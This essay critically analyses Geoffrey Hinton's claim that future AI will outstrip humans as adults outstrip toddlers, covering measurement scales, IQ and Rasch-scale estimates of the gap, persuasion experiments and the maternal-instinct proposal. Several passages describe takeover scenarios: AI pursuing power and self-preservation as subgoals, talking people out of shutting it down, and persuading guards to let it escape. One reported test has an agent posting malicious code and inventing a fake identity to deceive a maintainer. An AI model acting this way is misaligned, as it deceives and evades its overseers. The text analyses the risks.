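# Comparing intelligence gaps between humans with gaps between humans and AI: what the toddler and adult comparison assumes

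## What it takes to compare two gaps in intelligence

The toddler comparison is the claim that future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will exceed humans in intelligence by as much as an adult exceeds a toddler, or more. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, compares humans to three-year-olds. Some versions use a much bigger gap. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarises a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which AI comes to surpass human abilities by as much as humans surpass mice. People who make these comparisons usually mean that the AI would be far ahead of humans and that humans would have little say in what it did.

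The claim is stronger than it looks, because it compares two differences. To say that an AI is smarter than an adult, and an adult smarter than a toddler, one only has to put three minds in order. The toddler comparison adds something about the distances between them. Writing I for intelligence, it amounts to

I(AI) − I(adult) ≥ I(adult) − I(toddler).

Suppose a test gives the toddler 10 points, the adult 100 and the AI 200. The adult is then 90 points above the toddler and the AI is 100 points above the adult, so the claim is true. If we replace each score with its base-10 logarithm, the scores become 1, 2 and about 2.3. The order is the same, but the gaps are now 1 and about 0.3, so the claim is false. Unless there is a reason to prefer raw points to logarithms, or the reverse, the test doesn't settle how the gaps compare. Restating the claim in ratios, so that the AI is as many times smarter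 than the adult as the adult is than the toddler, doesn't help either. The adult has ten times the toddler's score, but the AI has only twice the adult's, so the claim is false for ratios even though it is true for differences in raw points.

The comparison needs a scale on which the toddler, the adult and the AI all have a place, and a unit that stays the same size along the whole scale. To serve as a warning, it also needs some reason to think that a gap in intelligence would give AI the kind of power over people that adults have over toddlers. Measuring the gap wouldn't establish this, because an AI could score far ahead of people and still not control them. An AI could also control people even if no one had a unit for measuring how far ahead it was.

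### Scales and units

The standard terms come from the psychologist Stevens (1946), who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any change that preserves the order loses nothing. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so one may change only the unit and the position of the zero. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one may change only the unit. Stevens's quick test for an interval scale is to square or cube all its values. If the scale still does its job, it is not an interval scale.

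Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example of an interval scale. Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *On Measurement Scales* that a place at 20°C is not twice as hot as a place at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit they are at 68 and 50 degrees. Ratios of differences, however, are the same in both units. The step from 20°C to 40°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the two steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-metre adult is twice as tall as a one-metre child in inches too.

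Read as a claim about differences, the toddler comparison needs only an interval scale. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) makes the same point about welfare, where an interval scale allows one improvement to be bigger than another. The comparison doesn't require a definition of zero intelligence, which Stevens also thought unnecessary. (The claim that an AI will be "a thousand times smarter" does require a zero.) But Stevens put intelligence on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and whether intelligence is a quantity at all is still disputed.

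The hardness of minerals shows how much can go wrong when all one has is an order. In 1812 the geologist Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals by which of them scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Later methods assign amounts. A sclerometer measures resistance to scratching, and the Rosiwal method measures the volume of material that a scratching tip removes under a known load. For five of the ten minerals the figures are:

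| Mineral | Mohs rank | Sclerometer | Rosiwal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talc | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Quartz | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Topaz | 8 | 200 | 175 |
| Corundum | 9 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Diamond | 10 | 1,500 | 140,000 |

Talc and quartz are six ranks apart on the Mohs scale, while corundum and diamond are only one rank apart. But when hardness is measured with a sclerometer, talc and quartz differ by 99, and corundum and diamond differ by 1,100, about eleven times as much. Subtracting Mohs ranks would therefore lead someone to conclude that the smaller gap is the larger one.

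The last two columns also differ. In both, the gap between corundum and diamond is larger than the gap between talc and quartz, but in the Rosiwal figures it is about 1,400 times larger. Even instruments with proper units can therefore give different answers to "how much bigger?", because they respond to different things. Temperature once had this problem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* recounts how the physicist Ernst Mach noticed that the fluids in thermometers expand at different rates, and that the ratio between their rates varies. He concluded that "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning until people agree on a standard fluid. For intelligence, the corresponding choice would be between measures such as speed, error rate and the hardest problem a mind can solve, and it isn't obvious that these would give similar gaps.

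*From Ordinality to Quantity* (Stone and Stenner, 2014) uses the history of hardness to argue for patience in the search for units, and suggests that it may take a century or two of failed attempts before anyone can confidently call an attribute merely ordinal. An imperfect unit can also be enough to compare gaps. Larroulet Philippi argues that many real scales fall between ordinal and interval, because researchers know something about how unequal the steps are. If they know that no step is three or more times as large as any other, then a gap of thirty steps is certainly larger than a gap of ten. An advocate of the toddler comparison could use this, because the further ahead the AI is on a reasonable scale, the more unequal the steps can be while the claim still holds.

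### Test scores within the human population

Human intelligence tests are the obvious place to look for a common scale. Their main empirical support is the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. For example, people who do better than average at verbal reasoning also tend to do better than average with numbers. Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) count this finding among the most replicated in psychology, in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*. Because of these correlations, a statistician can extract one factor, called the general factor or g, that accounts for much of the pattern. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests and predicts school results, income and longevity. It also doesn't depend much on the choice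 of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) notes that the g factors from two different, varied sets of tests correlate highly.

g describes differences within a population, which makes it hard to use as the scale for this comparison. If everyone in a sample could solve twice as many problems on every test, the correlations between tests would stay the same, and so would g's share of the variance. A sample of identical people would have no g, however clever they were. Psychologists also disagree about what g is. On the most common reading, it is a real general ability that causes people to do well or badly across tests. Schmank and colleagues contrast this with a theory in which no such ability exists. In this theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, the overlap produces the correlations, and g is an index of the result. If this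 theory is right, there is no particular reason to expect a mind built from other processes to have a position on g.

IQ scores have a further limitation. A modern score is a deviation IQ, which states how far a person stands from the average of their age group:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − age-group average) / (age-group standard deviation),

where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The commentator Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, describes such a score as locating a person in a crowd without giving an amount of anything. An average three-year-old and an average adult both score 100, since each has a different crowd.

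IQ compares people with other people, and beyond the human range there is nobody to compare with. An IQ of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve means roughly one person in 10⁴⁰. A commenter in the forum thread *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* contrasts this with breeding corn for protein. If a plant has more protein than any before it, we can still weigh that protein in grams. Standard deviations are then shorthand for an amount that has its own unit, but nobody has come up with such a unit for intelligence.

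### Ability profiles and dominance

One response is to replace the single number with an ability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability and no total. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think the argument has to lead to such a profile. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and no privileged way to list or weigh them. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different score.

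Combining dimensions into one ranking is a well-studied problem, and the results are discouraging but don't rule out an overall ranking. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) adapt Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings to show that, with three or more dimensions and three or more things to rank, no overall ranking based only on the order along each dimension can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One way out is to assume that amounts on different dimensions are comparable, which permits a weighted sum. Another is to accept that some pairs have no ranking. Hedden and Nebel add that the dimensions may not share a scale type, but argue that this doesn't rule out overall comparisons. They doubt that one method will suit every concept.

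Even if some pairs of minds can't be ranked, others can be ranked by dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at some. Suppose one mind scores 9 for memory and 4 for reasoning, and another scores 5 and 7. Neither dominates, so which one counts as smarter depends on how much weight each ability gets. If the first mind scored 9 and 8 instead, it would dominate, and any set of positive weights would put it ahead. The arbitrariness that worries Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore matters much more when neither mind dominates than when one does.

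Dominance alone gives an order but doesn't measure distance. The same idea extends to gaps, though. If the AI's lead over the adult is at least as large as the adult's lead over the toddler on every ability, then the toddler comparison holds under any positive weights. This condition is very demanding, and it still requires an interval scale for each ability. It also fails wherever performance has a ceiling. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* gives the example of noughts and crosses, which a superintelligence plays perfectly but still can't win against a competent human. The AI's lead over the adult in that game is zero, while the adult's lead over the toddler is large.

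Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to dominance but looser. In the wording that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, a superintelligence is an intellect whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't use a single number, and "virtually all" allows exceptions. A second wording, which Wilks (2019) quotes and Bostrom concedes is vague, requires less breadth ("many very general cognitive domains") but makes the comparison with the best current human minds. Neither wording defines "greatly", so a system could qualify with a lead over people much smaller than an adult's over a toddler.

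It would be unfair, then, to reject superintelligence just because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a one-dimensional and potentially infinite quantity, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom's claims are weaker than that. The reply seems right about Bostrom's definition, but less clearly right about the rest of his book. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote him describing a machine that climbs from below the human baseline, through parity with it, to a level far beyond all of humanity combined, which assumes at least a rough common scale.

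### From intelligence to power

Another of Davis's objections would hold even if someone found a perfect unit of intelligence. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replies, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on the book, that the much larger increase before humans evolved had no such effect. An AI's relation to us may be like a human's to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control how the mouse lives.

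A commenter under the same post raises a related difficulty. Human capabilities have grown hugely over the past 20,000 years because people accumulated culture and technology, not because individuals became more intelligent. This is evidence against a simple rule that more intelligence brings more power. But it is not very reassuring about AI because, as the commenter adds, a superintelligent AI that had absorbed this culture and knowledge could have the power as well.

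The adult and the toddler are an awkward model because intelligence is not the adult's only advantage. Adults are also several times heavier, control the money and the house keys, and have legal authority. It is hard to say how much of their control would remain if intelligence were the only difference. A parent also has to outwit only one toddler at a time, usually one who can't call on others for help, whereas an AI trying to take control could face opposition from much of humanity. Bostrom lists abilities that would matter to such an AI, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. He counts an AI as having one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

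## Hinton's comparison of humans with three-year-olds

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. His best-known version of the toddler comparison comes from a talk on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports his warning that AI might one day control humans as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*, writes that the adult promises the child candy for completing a task. Both reporters paraphrase Hinton, so his exact words about candy are uncertain.

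MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* quotes a related remark from the same talk, reposted from Forbes. Hinton asked the audience to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds and working for them. "It wouldn't be very hard for them to get around you", he said, if they were smarter. The smarter party changes partway through, from the adult to "them", but it is still clear enough that he meant being the boss wouldn't do the children much good.

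Hinton has compared people facing smarter AI with small children since at least 2023. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him saying in May 2023 that AI systems much smarter than people could "get us to pull levers" that they couldn't pull themselves. In the same talk he likened people in that position to a two-year-old who is offered peas or cauliflower by a parent and doesn't realise he can refuse both. At Ai4 in August 2024 he made the point without the comparison to a child, and so without indicating how large the gap would be. He said that once AI systems are better than us, "it's not going to be hard for them to get control", as Buntz (2024) reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*.

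In 2026 Hinton made the comparison part of a definition of superintelligence, in a public lecture in Hobart, Australia, on 7 January (City of Hobart, *Will Artificial Intelligence take over?*). According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he described superintelligence either as an AI that would beat you in a debate about anything, or as one whose lead over you is like your lead over a three-year-old, or bigger. In October he told the Guardian that "we're creating alien beings" and have only a couple of years to adapt (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That description fits poorly with the toddler comparison, because an alien mind need not lie on the line from a human toddler to a human adult.

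By November, Hinton had changed the child's age from three to five. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that Hinton compared human oversight of AI to asking a five-year-old "to supervise an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence "could be much greater". "Tough" describes something other than intelligence, and it isn't clear how much the comparison depends on it to be persuasive.

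### The argument in steps

Hinton makes the argument in passing and doesn't list its premises. A fair reconstruction is:

1. AI will become more intelligent than humans across the board.
2. The gap will be at least as large as the gap between an adult and a three-year-old.
3. A party that is ahead by that much can steer the other, even when the other is formally in charge.
4. So humans could not keep control of such an AI by force or by rules.

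The conclusion is about what AI would be able to do, and Hinton argues separately that it would try. In a July 2025 interview, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes, he said that an AI agent needs to be able to set itself subgoals, much as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport. More power helps with almost any goal, and so does continuing to exist, so he expects agents to pursue both without being told to.

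To support the first premise, Hinton points to AI's record in games and mathematics, and to the ability of many copies of a model to pool what they learn. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, raised the view of another AI pioneer, Yann LeCun, that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Hinton replied that they were improving in all those areas, and progress since then has supported him. His predicted dates have been less accurate. In 2016 he predicted that AI would interpret most medical images within about five years, and he now says he was wrong by about a factor of three. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton replied that a few years earlier, rogue agents communicating among themselves had sounded like fiction to most people, "and it's all happened".

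Hinton's argument doesn't require AI to be ahead of humans "across the board". An AI could steer people even if it were bad at tying shoelaces, but it might not be able to if it were far ahead only in mathematics. The abilities that matter are those used to get one's way, such as planning, persuading and deceiving. The objection that intelligence has many dimensions is therefore less damaging here than it first appears, because Hinton could drop the single scale and claim only that AI will be far ahead in these abilities.

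Hinton would still have to say how large the gap is. He offers no measurement, and his switch from a three-year-old to a five-year-old suggests that he doesn't mean the age precisely. The Hobart wording creates a different problem. If superintelligence means AI that is as far ahead of us as we are of a toddler, then the second premise is true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build such an AI. In the same lecture, Hinton said that nearly all AI experts expect superintelligence within 20 years. But an expert who had Bostrom's looser definition in mind has not predicted a gap of that size.

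The debate test doesn't measure the size of the gap either. Winning every debate would show a reliable lead, but that lead could be large or small. A sprinter who is reliably a tenth of a second faster than her rival, for example, wins every race. Winning a debate also wouldn't show that the loser had changed their mind, let alone that they would do what the winner wanted.

More charitably, a "toddler-sized gap" could mean one with the same practical consequences as the gap between a toddler and an adult, in which the weaker party can't follow the other's plans, check its work or spot its tricks. This definition needs no unit of intelligence, and it is probably close to what Hinton means when he talks about supervision. But it partly builds the third premise into the second, because a "toddler-sized" gap is then big enough to allow steering by definition. The evidence that AI will open up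 such a gap has to come from somewhere other than the comparison.

### What gives an adult control over a toddler

In Toronto, Hinton also said that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. Even if there were none, it wouldn't follow that the more intelligent usually control the less intelligent, because often neither controls the other, as with Davis's elephant and mouse. The toddler comparison is more persuasive than a general rule about nature because adults plainly do control toddlers, but the reason they do is hard to work out.

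In the candy example, the adult has the candy, has money, can get to the shop and can reach the top shelf, while the child has no other supplier. Paying for cooperation doesn't require being smarter, since employers every day pay people who are smarter than they are. The three-year-old differs in how bad a deal the child will accept. Limited understanding matters here, as does lack of experience, and the two are hard to separate. A seven-year-old can persuade a younger brother to swap a dime for a nickel because the nickel is bigger. He doesn't need strength or legal authority to do this, but he does need to know what coins are worth and realise that his brother doesn't.

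Persuasion also often fails with toddlers. When a child refuses to get into the car seat, the parent picks the child up. Much of an adult's ability to control a toddler reliably comes from having this option, and a three-year-old with an adult's strength would be much harder to control. The difference in intelligence, I(adult) − I(toddler), therefore doesn't fully explain the adult's control.

Legal authority by itself seems to matter less. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, at the age of four. The adults around him were legally his subjects, roughly as in Hinton's playground, but his mother, Anne of Austria, and her chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, ran the country. The boy's title gave him no real control over them. Their power didn't rest only on being more capable than him, though. They also had the treasury and the army, and they depended on other adults going along with them.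 During the revolts known as the Fronde, opposition from other adults forced Mazarin into exile twice, which the young king couldn't have done himself. For Hinton's argument, this means formal authority is a weak safeguard against much more capable subordinates, but also that being far more capable than the nominal ruler isn't enough to secure power against everyone else.

Louis also grew up, and in 1661 he took over the government himself. Parents and regents know that the child will one day be an adult who remembers how they behaved and can make decisions about them, which gives them a reason for restraint besides affection. The toddler comparison understates the problem in this respect, because humans would remain toddlers relative to the AI. In Hinton's picture, it is the AI that grows. He often compares current systems to a cute tiger cub, whose owner had better be sure that it won't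 want to kill anyone when it is bigger.

Hinton would presumably reply to the point about strength and money that a smarter agent can get them, as his argument about subgoals predicts. It could get some of them without tricking anyone. In a 2025 interview in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he describes AI agents that make purchases with their user's credit card. People give agents that access because it is useful. An AI could also hire people to do physical work, and could gain something like legal authority by advising or deceiving those who hold it. It wouldn't need an adult's years of experience if it had learned from records of other people's experience.

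The reply is good, but it changes what has to be explained. An adult already controls the household when the toddler arrives, whereas AI starts out in a world where humans own the data centres, control the electricity and write the laws. It would have to gain its advantages while humans could still interfere. The toddler comparison describes how things might look if AI succeeded, but gives no reason to think it would. The outcome may depend on how much control people hand over voluntarily as well as on how intelligent the AI is.

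### Persuasion and the evidence from experiments

Hinton's preferred answer is that an AI could get everything else by talking. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), the transcript of a July 2025 podcast, an interviewer asks why people couldn't just cut the power to a dangerous AI. Hinton replies that it would talk to whoever was in charge of the button and convince them that pressing it would be terrible. In the TMTPost interview, he says the AI would warn that the electricity would stop working and the world would starve. That might be true if people had let AI run the grid, but then the AI would be hard to turn off because people depended on it, and it wouldn't have to outwit anyone.

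Hinton's favourite precedent is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when, he says, Donald Trump got people to invade a building without going there himself. The example supports the claim that words can be enough to make people act, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they work because of a gap in intelligence. Trump had the presidency and millions of people who already trusted him, and Hinton isn't suggesting that the gap between Trump and his followers was like the one between an adult and a toddler.

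In the podcast, Hinton said AI systems are "about as persuasive as a person", and he expects them to become much better. Several randomised experiments published in 2025 can be used to check the first claim.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the cases where the two differed, which is equivalent to 81% higher odds of shifting the participant towards its side. Without them, it had no statistically clear advantage over human opponents.

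Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran a test with more at stake in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. About 1,200 people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants went along with the AI about eight percentage points more often than with the human persuaders. This experiment comes closest of these to the candy example, because the persuaders sometimes argued for wrong answers, and participants who believed them lost money.

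The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, comparing conversations with AI against no persuasion. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Making a model larger added only about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, whereas training a model specifically to persuade helped much more. Opinions about presidential candidates seem harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale.

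Hinton's estimate of AI's persuasiveness in 2025 therefore looks about right, or slightly low. But if an adult and a three-year-old took turns at persuading another three-year-old, it would be surprising if the adult succeeded only eight percentage points more often. The models knew far more facts than the human persuaders and wrote much faster, yet they were only somewhat more persuasive. This is evidence against a simple link from intelligence to steering, but it doesn't refute Hinton's third premise, which is about a gap that doesn't exist yet. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and the experiments lasted only minutes, with strangers who had little reason to trust or depend on the AI.

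Average effects can also mislead about control, because an AI may need to persuade only one person. Suppose its best argument would convince one guard in a hundred to let it out. If it can try 300 guards, any of whom could open the door, and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If the door opens only when two particular guards both agree, the AI's chance of escape is 0.01², or one in 10,000, assuming their responses are independent. In reality the chance would be higher, because an argument that works on one guard is more likely to work on the other. Still, an equally persuasive AI is almost certain to escape in one arrangement and very unlikely to escape in the other, whether or not the guards are like toddlers.

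An incident from 2026 fits this picture better than it fits the candy story. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto, described a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project on GitHub. Field recounts that when the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second identity that posed as a user and vouched for the code. Human fraudsters have long used this trick, and they are not usually much smarter than their victims. It works because people believe something more readily when several others seem to agree.

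### The mother and the baby

At Ai4, Hinton followed the candy comparison by proposing that humans build AI with something like maternal instincts, since they won't be able to dominate much smarter systems. He called a mother controlled by her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In the TMTPost interview, he narrowed this to controllers that are *much* less intelligent, a necessary correction because people often take orders from less intelligent bosses. He attributed the baby's control to evolution. The mother can't bear the sound of crying, hormones reward her for looking after the baby, and she genuinely cares about it.

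This concedes that greater intelligence does not by itself settle who has control. The gap between a mother and a baby is larger than the one between an adult and a three-year-old, and the mother also has all the strength, money and legal authority, yet the baby still influences her. Hinton can keep his third premise by saying that a big lead *lets* the smarter party take control. He says something similar in the same interview, that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so we have to make it not want to. The argument then depends less on the size of the gap and more on what the AI wants. A much smarter AI that reliably cared about us might be safe, while a slightly smarter one that was hostile and controlled the power grid might not be.

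"Control" also overstates a baby's influence over its mother. A crying baby can get her out of bed, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it sees a doctor. Similarly, AI would look after humans, but humans would no longer run things. Hinton accepts this implication and says that the leaders of technology companies won't like it, because "we're the babies". Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, rejected the framing at the same conference. As Egan reports, she called instead for AI that "preserves human dignity and human agency". She objects to the goal itself, so her objection would apply even if the maternal instinct worked perfectly. It doesn't address Hinton's claim that humans won't be able to keep control.

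Other critics doubt that the maternal instinct could be built. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave when incentives change. The biological part of the objection seems weaker than the part about guarantees, because humans would need dependable behaviour from such an AI, and evolution's way of producing it may not be the only one. But nobody has shown how to produce it in a machine, and Hinton says he doesn't know how to do it technically. Boran adds that the metaphor treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, that the idea of a maternal instinct is doubtful, and that governance and accountability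 would be a better starting point.

Hinton himself has given another reason for doubt. Evolution favoured mothers whose babies survived, whereas companies favour AI systems that can do the most things. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, he told the Sana AI Summit in New York in May 2026 that the race to build such systems would probably lead to beings that aren't nice to us. He also complained that everybody was pursuing more intelligence although "there's a lot more to a being than intelligence". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language-model researchers aren't creating beings, only interactive fiction that predicts what beings would say. His objection matters if the plan depends on the AI really caring, but it matters less for Hinton's warning, since a system could manipulate people without having any inner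 life.

The care might not last, because an AI that can rewrite its own code could remove it. Hinton answers that a mother offered the chance to stop minding her baby's cries would usually refuse, because she would see that the baby would suffer. But he says only that *most* AI mothers would want to keep the instinct, and one exception could be very dangerous if it were powerful enough. His solution, in a lecture at Queen's University summarised by Stellar Moments in January 2026, is that the good AI mothers would have to restrain the bad ones, because humans couldn't. Humans would then be in a similar position to the young Louis XIV, who relied on some adults to protect him from others. In the same lecture, Hinton admitted that the proposal "is not very good".

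A more intelligent party might pay attention to a less intelligent one for reasons other than caring about it. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, argued at Ai4 for building collaborative relationships between humans and AI instead of trying to instil values. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel made a related suggestion after one of Hinton's talks in Toronto. According to the University of Toronto, she said that she doesn't have to be smarter than someone to be an interesting conversation partner, as long as she knows something they don't. People might have something to offer a much smarter AI in the same way. Toddlers sometimes have something to offer adults, for instance when only the toddler knows where they have put the car keys, but the adult's close attention lasts only until the keys are found.

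## How far apart a toddler and an adult are on intelligence tests

Hinton doesn't put a number on the gap between a three-year-old and an adult, but intelligence tests provide a way to calculate one. At least two families of tests have used scales that run from the age of two to old age. On one of these scales, the gap is about seven standard deviations of adult ability. Whether that figure is comparable to an AI's lead over an adult depends on what the unit means.

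### Mental age and the ratio IQ

The French psychologist Alfred Binet, who published the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon in 1905, preferred to describe children by their mental age, the age at which the average child performs as well as the tested child. Ruf (2003) explains in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* that test-makers work this out by giving each item to random samples of children of every age and finding the age at which half of them pass. A six-year-old who does as well as the average eight-year-old has a mental age of eight.

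The original intelligence quotient, or ratio IQ, divides this by the child's actual age:

ratio IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age.

A ratio IQ is mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a six-year-old who performs like an average eight-year-old scores 133. An average three-year-old scores 100, as does an average child of any other age. The formula doesn't work for adults. If people stop improving on a test at 18, an average 36-year-old has a ratio IQ of 50. Ruf notes that children's intellectual growth also has spurts and plateaus, so the same ratio can stand for different levels of ability at different ages. This was the main reason publishers replaced the ratio with the deviation IQ.

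Ratio IQ and deviation IQ both adjust for age, so neither can express the gap between a toddler and an adult. Mental age can, but its scale stops at peak adult performance because no age group does better on average. An AI that outperformed adults at their peak would have no mental age, so the scale couldn't be used to compare its lead over adults with an adult's lead over a toddler.

### The Rasch model and the W scale

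A better candidate for a common scale comes from a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each person has an ability θ and each test item has a difficulty d, both on the same scale, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The odds of success are P/(1 − P), so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Rearranging the formula shows that θ − d is the natural logarithm of the odds, so someone who is one unit more able than another person has about 2.7 times that person's odds of success on every item.

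The Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used American series, report these abilities as W scores. Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency* gives the conversion as

W = 500 + 9.1024 × θ,

where 500 is the score of the average ten-year-old. The odd-looking multiplier is 20/ln 9, which makes the success rates come out as round numbers. A person succeeds on 50% of items at their own level, 75% of items 10 points easier and 90% of items 20 points easier. On items 20 points harder, the rate is 10%. LaForte, McGrew and Schrank (2015), in *Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Early Cognitive and Academic Development*, call this an equal-interval scale, because the same distance between person and item has the same interpretation at any level of ability.

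Hardly any test item is useful for both a two-year-old and an adult, because either the two-year-old would nearly always fail it or the adult would nearly always pass. Test-makers instead give some of the same items to two-year-olds and four-year-olds, some to four-year-olds and seven-year-olds, and so on up to adults. They use these shared items to join the short scales for each age range into one long scale.

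The tasks along this scale differ greatly. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, the American descendant of Binet's test, has a Rasch-based scale that also sets the average ten-year-old at 500. Ruf's table of sample items starts at 425 with finding a toy car under a cup. It places repeating a two-word sentence at 435 and spotting what is absurd in a statement about icebergs at 505. The psychologist Nancy Bayley (1949) wrote of an earlier edition that the test goes by one name but its items "change in nature as they become more difficult".

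### The size of the gap

According to Ruf's table, the average child reaches 445 on the Stanford-Binet scale at two years and eleven months, and 450 at three years and three months. The average 16-year-old is at about 510 and the average 21-year-old is below 515. A child who has just turned three is therefore about 65 points behind a young adult. Years of mental age are a poor unit because children in the table gain 50 points in the roughly seven years before they turn ten, but only 10 points in the next six.

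To express the gap in standard deviations, one also needs to know how much adults differ from each other. McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues (2002), in *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline of Multiple Intellectual Abilities*, tested 1,193 people aged 2 to 95 twice on an older edition of the Woodcock-Johnson and fitted growth curves to the results. For overall cognitive ability, which averages seven separate abilities, the curve at age a is

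W = 500 − 75.2 + 117.7 × (e^(−0.0065a) − e^(−0.1165a)).

This gives about 457 at age three. The curve peaks at about 518 at age 26, when the standard deviation is 8.6 after removing measurement error. The gap is therefore 61 points, which is about seven adult standard deviations, or about six and a half if measurement error is included.

The estimate for the toddler is the weak point in this calculation. Only 163 participants were aged two to five when first tested, and only a few of those took tests of all seven abilities, so the figure for a three-year-old depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The Stanford-Binet gives a similar gap, which is reassuring. We can't check the figure against the newest Woodcock-Johnson because that test starts at age four (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, *WJ V Technical Abstract*).

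Under the model, a 61-point gap means that an average three-year-old would succeed about once in 800 attempts on tasks that an average 26-year-old gets right half the time. An AI with the same lead over that adult would score 579, and the adult would succeed about once in 800 attempts on tasks that the AI got right half the time. The best overall score among the 6,471 people whose results set the test's norms was 540, and someone at that level would succeed on those tasks about once in 70 attempts.

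This is a much clearer claim than "as far ahead of us as we are of toddlers", but it holds only if the AI fits the model. Tasks that are harder for people would have to be harder for the AI too. Suppose the AI solved 95% of calculus problems but only 60% of problems that involve counting blocks in a picture. Since people find the calculus much harder, no single value of θ would predict both results. A score of 579 also wouldn't show that the AI could control anyone, because none of the seven abilities involves persuading people or seeing through a trick.

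### Different tests and different yardsticks

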